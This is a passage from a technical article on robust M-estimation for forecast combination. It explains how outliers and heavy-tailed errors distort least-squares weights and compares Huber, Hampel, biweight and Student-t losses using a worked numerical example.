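# Robust M-estimation for combining forecasts when errors contain outliers or are not normal

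## Combining forecasts by least squares, and the errors that distort the weights

Forecast combination means merging several forecasts of the same quantity into one. A central bank, for example, may want to combine a model's forecast of next quarter's inflation with one from a survey of professional economists. The simplest method is a plain average. The usual alternative is a weighted sum, which multiplies each forecast by its own combination weight. Forecasters almost always estimate these weights by least squares, choosing the ones that would have minimized the sum of the combined forecast's squared past errors.

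Because the errors are squared, an error ten times the usual size counts a hundred times as much, and a single unusual quarter can determine the weights for as long as it stays in the sample. M-estimation, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, also minimises a total penalty over past errors, but the forecaster can choose a loss function (the penalty for an error of each size) that grows more slowly than the square or stops growing altogether. Least squares is the special case in which the loss is the square of the error.

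### Why combine at all

The modern literature starts with a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2001). They argued that most statisticians and businessmen, given two forecasts, try to pick the better one and discard the other, and that this is unwise if the aim is a good forecast, because the discarded one nearly always holds some useful independent information. It may use variables that the other leaves out, or assume a different relationship between the same variables. They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone.

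The size of the gain depends on how far the forecasters make the same mistakes. Suppose both forecasts are unbiased, meaning right on average. Write σ₁² and σ₂² for the variances of their errors and ρ for the correlation between them. Give forecast 1 the weight a and forecast 2 the weight 1 − a. The variance of the combined error is

a²σ₁² + (1 − a)²σ₂² + 2a(1 − a)ρσ₁σ₂

and the weight that makes it smallest is

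a = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

With this weight the combination is never worse than the better of the two forecasts. Clements (2017) shows in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting* that two equally accurate forecasts with error variance σ² and error correlation ρ give a combination with variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Combining them therefore removes a quarter of the error variance when the correlation is 0.5, but only a twentieth when it is 0.9.

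All this assumes that the forecaster knows the variances and the correlation. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate them from a short record of past errors, which is one reason the plain average is so hard to beat. Outliers in that record also affect the estimates and therefore the weights.

### The regression and its variants

In 1984 Granger and Ramanathan put the estimation of weights into the form of a regression. The actual values are the variable to explain, the individual forecasts are the explanatory variables, and the fitted coefficients are the weights. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, traces the idea back to Crane and Crotty in 1967, but credits the 1984 paper with the impetus for the econometric work that followed. With y for the actual value, f₁ to f_N for the forecasts and e for the error, the plainest form is

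y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_N f_N + e,

with no intercept and no limit on the weights. In matrix notation the least-squares weights are (F′F)⁻¹F′y, where F has a row for each past period and a column for each forecast.

A second version adds an intercept w₀. If the forecasts tend to be half a point too low, the intercept can add the half point back.

The version closest to Bates and Granger drops the intercept and requires the weights to add up to one. The reason is a small piece of algebra. If eᵢ is the error of forecast i, the error of the combination is

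(1 − Σwᵢ)·y + Σwᵢeᵢ.

When the weights sum to one, the first term vanishes, and a combination of unbiased forecasts is itself unbiased. When they sum to 0.9, the combined error includes a tenth of the actual value. In *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) repeat Diebold's point that if the actual series is correlated from one period to the next, this term makes the combined errors correlated too, even when the individual forecasters' errors are not. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) note in their review, *Forecast combinations*, that least squares under the sum-to-one constraint gives exactly the Bates–Granger weights.

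Some forecasters also forbid negative weights, assuming that every forecast contributes something useful. These weights have no closed formula and must be found numerically. In work reviewed by Wang and colleagues, Gunter and Aksu found that non-negative weights were at least as accurate as the simple average and more accurate than the other regression methods. Víšek (2001) argues against the restriction in *Combining Forecasts Using the Least Trimmed Squares*. Forecasters who share information can all misread it in the same way, and the truth then lies outside the range of their forecasts, where only a combination with a negative weight can reach it.

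Which version is best has been in dispute since 1984. Granger and Ramanathan recommended the intercept and free weights, and reported that this beat the sum-to-one practice on quarterly hog prices, both within the sample and out of sample (on periods not used in the estimation). The within-sample result is uninformative, because removing a restriction can never worsen a least-squares fit to the data it uses. Out of sample, the extra coefficients reduce precision. Clemen (1986) made this argument in *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts*, and found small gains from restricting the weights on forecasts of US national product. The evidence from these two studies is limited. If the forecasts are roughly unbiased and the record is short, the sum-to-one form seems the better default, and with two forecasts it leaves only one number to estimate.

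### Two forecasts, eight periods

With weights a and 1 − a the regression is y = a·f₁ + (1 − a)·f₂ + e. Subtract f₂ from both sides:

y − f₂ = a(f₁ − f₂) + e.

Call the left side d and the difference between the forecasts x. Then d = ax + e, a straight line through the origin, and least squares gives

a = Σxd / Σx².

The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* fit this equation, and Víšek uses the same subtraction to impose the constraint on any number of forecasts. The variable d is the error of forecast 2, and d − x is the error of forecast 1. The residual for a past period is d − ax.

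The table shows a small invented record. Its last row repeats period 8, but assumes that an event neither forecaster could have foreseen raised the actual value by 6.

| Period | x | d (error of forecast 2) | d − x (error of forecast 1) | x·d | Residual at a = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −0.2 |
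| 4 | −2 | −1.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 6 | −1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 7 | 2 | 1.4 | −0.6 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 8 | −2 | −1.3 | 0.7 | 2.6 | −0.1 |
| 8, with the shock | −2 | 4.7 | 6.7 | −9.4 | 5.9 |

Without the shock, Σxd = 12 and Σx² = 20, so a = 0.60. Forecast 1 is more accurate than forecast 2 (its squared errors sum to 3.40, against 7.40) and gets the larger weight. The combination's squared errors sum to only 0.20, because the two forecasts tend to miss in opposite directions.

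The shock changes the last product from 2.6 to −9.4. The other seven add up to 9.4, so Σxd = 0 and least squares gives the better forecaster a weight of a = 0.00.

Neither forecaster's skill has changed. Forecast 2 happened to be 2 units higher than forecast 1 in period 8, so when the actual value rose sharply, forecast 2 missed by 4.7 and forecast 1 by 6.7. Squaring the errors turns this luck into a large advantage for forecast 2. At a = 0.60 the shocked period has a residual of 5.9 and adds 34.81 to the sum of squares, while the other seven periods together add 0.19. At a = 0 the seven ordinary periods fit much worse and add 5.71, but the shocked period adds only 22.09. The total falls from 35.00 to 27.80, so least squares favours a = 0 over a = 0.60, even though this makes seven fits much worse and improves the eighth only modestly.

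The slope of the loss shows the same thing, because it measures each period's pull on the weight a. For squared loss, the pull is proportional to x times the residual, and the pulls sum to zero at the least-squares solution. With a held at 0.60, no ordinary period has a pull above 0.4 in absolute value, but the shocked period's pull is −11.8. The weight must fall to zero before the other seven periods balance the shocked one.

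A shock of size s in a period with forecast difference x moves the estimated weight by s·x/Σx², here 6 × (−2)/20 = −0.60. The effect is proportional to the shock and has no limit, so a shock of 12 would have made the weight −0.60. For a given shock, the direction depends on which forecast was higher. The same shock of 6 in period 7, where x = 2, would have raised the weight to 1.20. In a period when the two forecasts were equal, it would not have changed the weight.

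The usual variants of the regression do not help either. Adding an intercept to d = ax + e leaves the weight at 0.00, because x averages zero over the eight periods, and the estimated intercept of 0.75 would raise every later forecast by that amount. Requiring nonnegative weights does not correct the error, because zero is allowed.

The weights on real forecasts are probably more sensitive to a shock than those in the example, because forecasters read the same news, so their forecasts lie close together and Σx² is small. Halving every difference in the example cuts Σx² from 20 to 5, and the same shock then moves the weight by 1.20 instead of 0.60. Clemen and Winkler (1986) note that estimated weights can be quite unstable without large data sets, especially when the forecasts are highly correlated, as economic forecasts often are. *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts* treats this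 instability as an important reason why elaborate weighting schemes do poorly in practice. The weights can therefore be unstable even when the errors are well behaved, and an outlier makes them less reliable.

### Telling the unusual errors apart

A large error can have several causes, and the right response depends on the cause. The most useful way to diagnose it is to plot the errors against the date, with one line for each forecaster.

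The shock in the example is an outcome outlier because the actual value lies far from what all the forecasts suggested. Every line in the plot jumps at the same date, by the same amount and in the same direction, and then returns. The shock raises both errors in period 8 by exactly 6. The regression literature calls such a point a vertical outlier, because it lies far above or below the fitted line while its explanatory variables are ordinary. *Econometric applications of high-breakdown robust regression techniques* (2017) reports that removing a single vertical outlier, Zambia, from a data set of De Long and Summers drastically changed the regression results.

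A wild forecast looks different. One forecaster's line spikes and the others stay where they were. Because the forecasts are the explanatory variables, this produces a leverage point, a period whose x is itself extreme. Suppose there was no shock in period 8, but forecast 1 stood ten units too high. Then x is 8 instead of −2, d is still −1.3, and

a = (9.4 − 10.4)/(16 + 64) = −0.01.

The damage is about the same as before, but the period that causes it now has a residual of only −1.2, smaller in size than the 1.4 in period 7. A forecaster checking the residuals would miss it. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) explains that leverage points pull the least-squares fit towards them, so the bad ones often do not show up in a classical analysis. The plot of the individual errors does show the problem, since forecaster 1 missed by 9.3 in that period.

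Least squares takes weight away from a forecaster who makes a wild forecast. If we add the ten extra units to forecast 2 instead, a, the weight on forecast 1, rises to 0.91. This may be right if the forecaster is erratic and will do it again, but it is wrong if someone mistyped a number.

A period with high leverage does not always distort the weight. If forecaster 1 had made an extreme forecast, giving x = 8, and the outcome had followed, with d = 4.8, the weight would have stayed at 0.60 and its standard error would have halved. Statisticians call this a good leverage point. A bad leverage point is a period with an extreme x that does not fit the pattern of the rest. With many forecasts, inspecting the data by eye is not enough to tell them apart, and *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) describes an outlier map that can. The map plots each period's residual from a robust fit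 against a robust measure of how far its explanatory variables lie from the bulk of the data, which separates vertical outliers from good and bad leverage points.

Which observations have high leverage depends on the form of the regression. When the weights are constrained to sum to one, the explanatory variable is the difference between the forecasts, so a quarter in which both forecasters predict the same collapse has no special leverage. In the unrestricted regression, the explanatory variables are the levels of the forecasts, so the same quarter has a great deal of leverage.

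Recording errors can look like either kind. A wrong digit in the file of actual values moves every line in the plot, as a common shock does, while a wrong digit in a stored forecast moves only one. *Measurement Errors as Bad Leverage Points* (2018) argues that errors in an explanatory variable generally act as bad leverage points, which flatten the least-squares slope. The fall from 0.60 to −0.01 is an extreme case. Checking the source before choosing a robust method is worthwhile, because correcting a wrong value is better than giving it less weight.

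Data revisions are harder, since both versions of the number are genuine. Statistical offices publish a first estimate of output and then change it, sometimes years later, so the size of a forecast error depends on which figure counts as the actual value. Harvey and Newbold (2000), in *Properties of Macroeconomic Forecast Errors*, score forecasts of US output growth against the first published figures. Vávra (2018), in *Assessing Distributional Properties of Forecast Errors*, says it is "far from clear" which version to use and chooses the latest. Either choice is defensible, but mixing them will create outliers. In the plot, a revision to a single period again looks like a common shock.

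On the plot, a lasting change in who forecasts well appears as one line that moves away from the others and stays away. Bates and Granger's second example contains such a change. Clements reprints its errors, which come from forecasting a British output index for gas, electricity and water with a straight-line trend and an exponential trend. Up to 1961 the straight line was the better forecast, with squared errors that sum to about 34, against 73 for the exponential trend. From 1962 to 1965 the straight line missed by 7.0, 8.8, 6.1 and 8.0, always too low, while the exponential trend never missed by more than 2.8. Least squares on the errors up to 1961 gives the straight line a weight of about 0.76, but the best weight over the whole period is 0.16. The four large errors reflect a lasting change and should not be discounted as accidents. In 1962, though, nobody could have known this from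 the plot, because a single large error at the end of a record looks the same whether it is a passing accident or the start of a new regime.

Finally, some large errors have no special cause and occur because the error distribution is heavy-tailed, with more very large errors than the normal distribution allows, or skewed, with a longer tail on one side. In the plot, these errors appear at scattered dates, and no forecaster or episode stands out. Harvey and Newbold looked for this pattern in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, using only forecasters with at least thirty recorded forecasts. They measured kurtosis, a statistic based on fourth powers that equals 3 for a normal distribution and rises with the weight of the tails. It averaged about 6.5 or more for inflation and output growth, and about 4.5 for unemployment. The errors of the mean forecast across forecasters were also heavy-tailed,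 with kurtosis between roughly 4 and 8. The errors for inflation and unemployment were also skewed, in opposite directions.

Their figures for inflation and growth correspond to a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with about five degrees of freedom. An error of more than four standard deviations occurs about once in 280 periods under that distribution, compared with about once in 16,000 under a normal distribution.

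The evidence for other countries is weaker. Vávra objects that the usual tests of normality assume errors that are independent over time, which forecast errors usually are not. A test that allows for this dependence, applied to 84 quarters of consensus forecasts for the G7 countries, rejected normality at the 10% level in 52% of the output growth series and 26% of the inflation series. Symmetry looked like a reasonable assumption. The inflation errors are highly persistent, which makes the test less able to detect non-normality, so the 26% is probably too low.

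### What least squares loses without normal errors

The standard justification for least squares is the Gauss–Markov theorem, which does not require normal errors. If the errors average zero, have the same variance and are uncorrelated, least squares has the smallest variance of all linear unbiased estimators. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) states and proves the theorem. A linear estimator is a weighted sum of the actual values, with multipliers that depend only on the forecasts. In the example, a is the sum of the eight values of d, each multiplied by x/20. The multiplier for period 8 is −0.10 whether d is −1.3 or 4.7. No linear estimator can give the 4.7 a smaller multiplier because it is an outlier, so the theorem compares least squares only with methods that share this weakness.

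If the errors are normal, least squares is the best of all unbiased estimators, linear or not. Without normality, it is guaranteed to be the best only among linear unbiased estimators, a restriction that Víšek calls drastic.

Hansen (2022) argued that the Gauss-Markov theorem could drop the word "linear", which would have weakened the case for robust estimators, but the word cannot be dropped in any useful sense. *A Modern Gauss-Markov Theorem?* (2022) shows that Hansen's version requires a stricter kind of unbiasedness, which brings linearity back indirectly. Lei and Wooldridge (2022), in *What Estimators Are Unbiased For Linear Models?*, recount that no nonlinear unbiased estimator existed under the conditions of the earlier version, so it compared least squares only with linear estimators; Hansen's final version added conditions under which some nonlinear unbiased estimators do exist.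 Robust estimators of the weights are unbiased when the errors are symmetric, but not under every error distribution that the theorem admits, so the theorem does not compare them with least squares.

The precision lost by using least squares depends on the tails of the error distribution. If the errors follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the variance of the best estimator is 80% of the variance of least squares in large samples. The best estimator therefore needs 80 quarters of data to match the precision of least squares with 100, which is five years less.

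## Choosing the loss function

An M-estimator keeps the regression of the actual values on the forecasts and changes only the penalty on the residuals. Write rₜ for the residual in period t and s for the scale, the typical size of a residual, and suppose for now that the forecaster knows s. Write ρ for the loss. The M-estimate of the combination weights is the set w₁ to w_N that minimises

Σ ρ(rₜ/s), where rₜ = yₜ − w₁f₁ₜ − … − w_N f_Nₜ.

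Dividing by s puts every residual in scale units, so that the loss treats inflation errors and output errors alike.

A second definition comes from calculus. At a smooth minimum the derivative with respect to every weight is zero, which gives one estimating equation for each forecast i:

Σ ψ(rₜ/s) fᵢₜ = 0.

The influence curve ψ is the slope of ρ. With two forecasts and weights that sum to one, and with x and d as before, the equation is Σ ψ((d − ax)/s)·x = 0. As under least squares, the terms sum to zero at the estimate, but each term is now x times ψ of the scaled error instead of x times the error itself.

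Dividing ψ(u) by u gives a third form. The ratio is the robustness weight of a period (not to be confused with the combination weights, which multiply forecasts). Writing v for it, the estimating equation becomes

a = Σvxd / Σvx².

This is least squares with less weight on some periods. Because v depends on the residuals and the residuals depend on a, the forecaster has to solve the equation iteratively.

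### Six losses

The table gives the formulas for u ≥ 0. For negative u, the loss and the robustness weight are the same as at |u|, and ψ changes sign.

| Loss | ρ(u) | ψ(u) | Robustness weight ψ(u)/u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | u²/2 | u | 1 |
| Absolute | u | 1 | 1/u |
| Huber | u²/2 up to k; ku − k²/2 beyond | u up to k; k beyond | 1 up to k; k/u beyond |
| Hampel three-part | u²/2 up to h₁; h₁u − h₁²/2 up to h₂; h₁(h₂ + h₃ − h₁)/2 − h₁(h₃ − u)²/(2(h₃ − h₂)) up to h₃; h₁(h₂ + h₃ − h₁)/2 beyond | u up to h₁; h₁ up to h₂; h₁(h₃ − u)/(h₃ − h₂) up to h₃; 0 beyond | 1 up to h₁; h₁/u up to h₂; h₁(h₃ − u)/(u(h₃ − h₂)) up to h₃; 0 beyond |
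| Tukey biweight | (c²/6)(1 − (1 − u²/c²)³) up to c; c²/6 beyond | u(1 − u²/c²)² up to c; 0 beyond | (1 − u²/c²)² up to c; 0 beyond |
| Student-t | (ν/2)·ln(1 + u²/ν) | u/(1 + u²/ν) | 1/(1 + u²/ν) |

The forecaster must choose the constants k, h₁ to h₃, c and ν. *Definitions of ψ-Functions Available in Robustbase* (Koller and Mächler, 2024), which documents an R package, lists k = 1.345 for Huber, c = 4.685 for the biweight, and constants of about 1.35, 3.16 and 7.21 for Hampel. All three choices reduce precision by 5% when the errors are normal. The next table uses these constants, with ν = 5 for the Student-t loss, to show what happens to residuals of 1, 3 and 10 scale units.

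| Loss | ψ at 1 | ψ at 3 | ψ at 10 | Weight at 1 | Weight at 3 | Weight at 10 | ρ at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 1.00 | 3.00 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50.0 |
| Absolute | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 10.0 |
| Huber | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 12.5 |
| Hampel | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 6.1 |
| Biweight | 0.91 | 1.04 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 3.7 |
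| Student-t, ν = 5 | 0.83 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 7.6 |

Squared loss gives a residual of 10 ten times the pull of a residual of 1. Under absolute loss, a residual of 0.01 pulls as hard as one of 10, because only the sign matters. Huber's loss is a compromise between the two. It matches squared loss for residuals up to a threshold, here 1.345, and caps the pull of larger ones, so residuals of 3 and 10 pull equally hard. *Optimal tradeoffs between variance and sensitivity, via Hellinger-Kantorovich geometry* (2026) describes this compromise for the simplest problem, estimating the centre of a sample, where Huber's estimate moves from the median to the mean as the threshold grows from zero.

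Hampel's loss matches Huber's almost exactly for residuals of 1 and 3, but a residual's pull on the estimate then declines linearly, reaching zero at 7.21. The biweight also reduces the pull to zero, in one smooth curve. It discounts even small residuals slightly, leaves a residual of 3 with about a third of its full weight, and gives a residual of 10 no weight. The Student-t loss gives a residual of 10 a weight of 0.05, and its weights never reach zero.

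"Bounded" and "redescending" cause confusion because a writer may mean either ρ or ψ. Huber's ρ is unbounded because it rises linearly for large errors, but its ψ is bounded because the slope of that line is constant. The biweight's ρ is bounded at c²/6 = 3.66, and its ψ redescends to zero. The Student-t loss falls between them, since its ρ rises without limit but ever more slowly, and its ψ approaches zero. Koller and Mächler reserve "redescending" for ψ curves that reach zero at a finite rejection point, and call the Student-t curve "weakly redescending".

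In the eight-period example, the shock cut the least-squares weight from 0.60 to 0.00. Suppose the scale is 0.2, about the size of the ordinary residuals. Huber's loss caps the influence of any residual beyond 1.345 × 0.2 = 0.269 and gives a = 0.55. The Student-t loss gives 0.58, and the Hampel and biweight losses both give 0.59, the same as least squares without period 8. Doubling the shock would leave Huber's estimate unchanged, because the influence of period 8 is already capped. For a shock like this one, replacing the squared loss with a robust loss matters far more than which robust loss is chosen.

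### The error distributions behind the losses

Minimising some of these losses is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation. If the errors have density f, the maximum likelihood weights minimise the sum of −ln f over the residuals, so ρ = −ln f up to constants. Squared loss corresponds to normal errors, and absolute loss to Laplace errors, whose density has a sharp peak and tails that fall off exponentially. Huber's loss corresponds to a density that is normal in the middle and has Laplace tails beyond k. The Student-t loss corresponds to the t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, which makes ν = 5 a natural choice for the inflation and growth errors that Harvey and Newbold measured.

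The Hampel and biweight losses are not the negative log-likelihood of any error distribution. Each loss ρ is constant for large errors, so exp(−ρ) levels off above zero and the area under it is infinite, which means it cannot be scaled into a probability density.

Let f be the density of the errors. Under mild conditions, the loss −ln f gives the smallest large-sample variance of any loss, a standard result set out in *Optimal convex M-estimation via score matching* (Feng, Kao and colleagues, 2024). Forecasters don't know f, but if the errors are symmetric around zero and independent of the forecasts, a symmetric loss based on a wrong guess still leads to the right weights in a long record, though it estimates them less precisely. A wrong guess about f causes more trouble when the errors are skewed.

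### Efficiency, and a comparison under contamination

In large samples, the variance of the estimated weight a is V/Σx², and with several forecasts V multiplies the matrix (F′F)⁻¹. The forecasts determine Σx², and the loss and the error distribution determine

V = E[ψ(e)²] / (E[ψ′(e)])².

The numerator measures how much the pulls vary from period to period. The denominator measures how quickly the pulls change when the weight moves away from its true value. A loss therefore has a small V if its pulls are steady but respond strongly to a wrong weight. An estimator's efficiency for a given error distribution is the smallest V that any estimator can reach, divided by the estimator's own V.

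Suppose that 90% of errors come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the other 10% come from one with standard deviation 3, and the scale is 1.

For least squares, ψ(e) = e and ψ′ = 1, so V is the variance of the errors, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.80.

For absolute loss, ψ² is always 1. The slope of ψ is zero except for a jump of 2 at the origin, so E[ψ′] is twice the density at zero. That density is 0.399 × (0.9 + 0.1/3) = 0.372, so V = 1/(2 × 0.372)² = 1.80. This matches the least-squares value only by coincidence, because of the numbers used here.

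For Huber's loss, ψ′ is 1 for errors smaller than 1.345 in size and 0 for larger ones, so E[ψ′] is the share of smaller errors, which is 0.9 × 0.821 + 0.1 × 0.346 = 0.774. The average of ψ² is 0.710 for the ordinary errors and 1.386 for the wide ones, or 0.778 overall, so V = 0.778/0.774² = 1.30.

The next table adds the biweight and two other error distributions, one purely normal and one in which the wide errors have standard deviation 10.

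| Loss | All errors normal | 10% with standard deviation 3 | 10% with standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 1.00 | 1.80 | 10.90 |
| Absolute | 1.57 | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| Huber, k = 1.345 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.44 |
| Biweight, c = 4.685 | 1.05 | 1.28 | 1.23 |

The values in the normal column follow a closed formula in *Minimax Robust Designs for M-Estimated Models* (2026). As Huber's constant grows, the formula's value falls from π/2 = 1.57 for absolute loss to 1 for least squares. Least squares is the best estimator for normal errors, so the efficiency is 1/1.05 = 95% for Huber loss and 1/1.57 = 64% for absolute loss.

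A forecaster who uses Huber's loss on normal errors needs about 105 quarters of data to match what least squares gets from 100. When 10% of errors are three times as wide, least squares needs about 139 quarters to match what Huber's loss gets from 100. The extra data Huber's loss needs under normal errors is therefore small compared with the data it can save. Absolute loss, which many people try first, is a poor choice under mild contamination. It beats least squares only when the wide errors are very wide, and even then Huber's loss does better.

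The table's figures assume a large sample, independent errors and a known scale. Forecast records often have forty or eighty quarters, and the errors of forecasts made several quarters ahead tend to be correlated because the forecast periods overlap. Kim (2026), in *Essays on Robust Time Series Estimation and Forecasting under Outliers and Fat Tails*, derives the variance of Huber's estimator for serially correlated errors in a regression on smooth trend curves. With such errors, the numerator of V includes the correlations between the pulls of different periods as well as E[ψ²]. If these correlations are positive, as they usually will be for overlapping forecasts, the variance is larger than in the table, for least squares as well as for the robust losses.

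### Huber's minimax result

The contamination example assumes a particular shape for the distribution of the bad errors, but in practice that shape is what forecasters know least about. Huber's 1964 paper, reprinted as *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1992), drops that assumption. Suppose a known share ε of the errors comes from an unknown distribution, symmetric around zero, and the rest are standard normal. A loss's worst case is the largest V that any such unknown distribution can produce. Huber proved that the loss with the smallest worst case is quadratic for errors within ±k and linear beyond, where k depends only on ε.

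Because |ψ| cannot exceed k, V is largest when all the contaminating errors fall beyond ±k, where each adds k² to the numerator of V and nothing to the denominator. With ε = 10% and k = 1.345, this maximum is 1.50. The best k for that share of contamination is about 1.14, which lowers the maximum only to 1.49, so the exact choice of k hardly matters to the worst case. Under least squares, V grows without limit as the contaminating errors become more spread out.

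The guarantee covers only symmetric contamination and applies to estimating a single centre. It extends to regression weights as long as the errors are independent of the forecasts. A wildly wrong forecast breaks that condition, because the same mistake makes both the forecast and the error extreme.

### Huber's loss as a shift in each period

Huber's fit can also come from ordinary least squares with an extra term. Give every past period its own shift γₜ, an amount by which some event moved the actual value, and charge a price for using it. In the two-forecast case, choose a and all the shifts to minimise

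½ Σ (dₜ − axₜ − γₜ)² + λ Σ |γₜ|.

Without the penalty, the shifts would absorb every residual and leave no information for estimating a. The L1 penalty, which applies to the absolute size of the shifts, sets most of them to exactly zero.

With a held fixed, the best shift γ for a period depends on its residual r. If |r| is less than λ, any shift would add more to the penalty than it takes off the squared error, so γ = 0 and the period contributes r²/2. If |r| is greater than λ, the best shift equals the excess over λ and leaves a remainder of size λ. The period then contributes λ²/2 from the remainder and λ(|r| − λ) from the penalty on the shift, for a total of λ|r| − λ²/2. Together, the two cases give Huber's loss with threshold λ. Kim proves this for time-series regressions and uses it to split US output per head into a trend, a cycle and outliers.

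In the example λ is 0.269. At a = 0.55 the residual in period 8 is 5.8, so the estimated shift is 5.53. Period 7, with a residual of 0.30, gets a shift of 0.03. Subtracting both shifts from d and running least squares on all eight periods gives 0.55 again. The method identifies the shock without anyone marking the quarter, and its estimate of the size is a little below the true 6. The remaining 0.269 of the period 8 residual stays in the regression and still affects the fit, which is why Huber's estimate is lower than the 0.59 that comes from deleting the period.

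She and Owen (2010), in *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, extend the link to other losses. The shift and ψ add up to the residual, so a redescending ψ is equivalent to a shift that absorbs the whole of a gross error. The penalty that produces such a shift stops rising, or nearly stops, when the shift is large. In the extreme case the shift is either zero or the entire residual, which in effect adds a dummy variable for each outlying quarter.

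### Breakdown point

Efficiency describes performance when the bad errors are a fixed share of a long record. The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can drive an estimate to any value. One bad period is enough to do this to least squares, so its breakdown point approaches zero as the record gets longer. The median of a single series has a breakdown point of one half, the highest possible, since beyond that the bad data outnumber the good.

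How well Huber's loss protects against outliers depends on which data are bad. If only the actual values can be wrong, a bad period's pull on the weight is at most k|x|, and the good periods can balance the bad ones as long as the bad ones account for less than half of the total of |x|. In the example, that total is 12 and no period has |x| above 2, so any two actual values could be arbitrarily wrong and the weight would stay bounded.

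A single bad forecast can also spoil Huber's estimate. Suppose that there was no shock in period 8 but forecast 1 was fourteen units too high, so that x = 12 and d = −1.3. Period 8 can now contribute up to 12k to the estimating equation, while the other seven periods, whose |x| add up to 10, can contribute at most 10k together. The fitted line therefore has to pass almost through the bad point for the contributions to balance. Huber's estimate is −0.09, slightly worse than the −0.04 from least squares. Absolute loss has the same weakness for the same reason. The biweight, from a sensible starting value, gives 0.59, because at a weight of 0.59 the residual of period 8 is far beyond the rejection point.

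She and Owen show the same failure on a well-known artificial data set of 75 points. The first ten points are outliers with extreme regressors, and the next four also have extreme regressors but fit the pattern. The L1 version, which is Huber's method, flagged the four good points and missed all ten outliers, and no value of λ fixed this. The version that either removes a residual entirely or leaves it alone flagged all ten outliers and no other points.

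### One minimum or several

People still use a monotone ψ because it goes with a convex loss, one whose curve never bends downwards. A sum of convex losses is also convex, so any local minimum is the overall minimum and every sensible algorithm reaches it.

More than one weight may minimize the absolute loss. In the example with the shock, the sum of absolute residuals is at its minimum of 6.8 for every a from 0.50 to 0.55, and the software picks one of these values. The minimum of Huber's loss can also be flat, but in a one-weight problem this happens only if every period with nonzero x has its residual in the linear part of the loss.

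Redescending losses offer no such assurance. In the same example, the biweight fully rejects residuals larger than 4.685 × 0.2 = 0.94 in absolute value. At a = 0.585, seven periods fit well and the shocked one has no influence. If each fully rejected period contributes 1 to the loss, the total is 1.61. But a = −2.35 is also a local minimum, where the line passes exactly through the shocked period and the loss rejects the seven good ones, for a total of 7. Between these minima, at a = −1 for instance, every residual exceeds 0.94 in absolute value and all eight values of ψ are zero, so the estimating equation holds although the weight fits none of the periods. Finding the right solution requires comparing the total losses, which an algorithm that moves downhill from a bad start never does. The result therefore depends on the starting value, and the review *Robust Linear Regression* (2014) states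 that these estimators resist leverage points only if the initial fit has a high breakdown point.

A convex loss function gives up some precision when errors have heavy tails. Feng and colleagues calculate how much for Cauchy errors, whose tails are so heavy that the variance is infinite. The best convex loss there looks much like Huber's and keeps 87.8% of the efficiency of maximum likelihood, while the Cauchy likelihood typically has several local extrema. Feng and colleagues also construct a density for which no convex loss keeps any efficiency, so there is no general limit on how much can be lost. Errors like those in the inflation and growth surveys have much lighter tails than the Cauchy distribution, so a convex loss should give up less than 12% of the efficiency.

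A convex loss such as Huber's also has an advantage for combining forecasts, because a run of large errors may be the start of a lasting change, as it was for the British output forecasts in 1962. Under Huber's loss, each such error still has an influence of k, so the weights move as the errors accumulate. Under the biweight, an error beyond the rejection point has no influence, so the estimate can stay at the old weights for a long time even as evidence against them builds up.

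With two or three forecasts, a short record and outliers that are mostly shocks to the outcome, Huber's loss is probably the better default. The biweight or Hampel's loss is better when the data may contain a wild forecast or an uncorrected recording error, provided that the forecaster starts from a resistant fit. Both fits are quick to compute. If they give nearly the same combination weights, the choice does not matter. If they differ, the forecaster can look up the periods to which the biweight gives no weight.

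## Setting the scale and the tuning constant

The eight-period example used a scale of 0.2 without explanation. A forecaster has to estimate the scale from the same residuals that contain the outliers, and a bad estimate can undo the benefit of a robust loss.

### Why the standard deviation will not do

A robust loss changes its behaviour at a fixed threshold, so its results depend on the units unless the residuals are divided by a scale. For example, applying Huber's loss with k = 1.345 to the raw residuals of the shocked record gives forecast 1 a weight of 0.42 when errors are in percentage points. In fractions, an error of 5.9 becomes 0.059, no residual reaches the threshold, and the weight is 0.00, as under least squares. In basis points, nearly every residual exceeds the threshold, and the weight is about 0.53, as under absolute loss. Dividing by a scale removes this dependence because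 the scale changes with the units.

If the scale is the standard deviation of the residuals, the obvious choice, an outlier can inflate it enough to look almost ordinary. Statisticians call this masking. In this record, the shock raises the standard deviation from 0.17 to 1.99, so its residual of 4.7 is only 2.4 scale units.

A larger shock would not stand out any better, because when the regression estimates one weight from n periods, no residual from the least-squares fit can exceed √((n − 1)(1 − h)) standard deviations, where h is the period's leverage, x²/Σx². For period 8 the limit is 2.37. For a period of average leverage, the limit is below 4.685 when the record has fewer than 24 periods, so the biweight with this scale cannot fully reject that period's least-squares residual, however large the shock.

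### The median absolute deviation

The usual replacement is the median absolute deviation, or MAD:

s = 1.4826 × median of |rₜ|.

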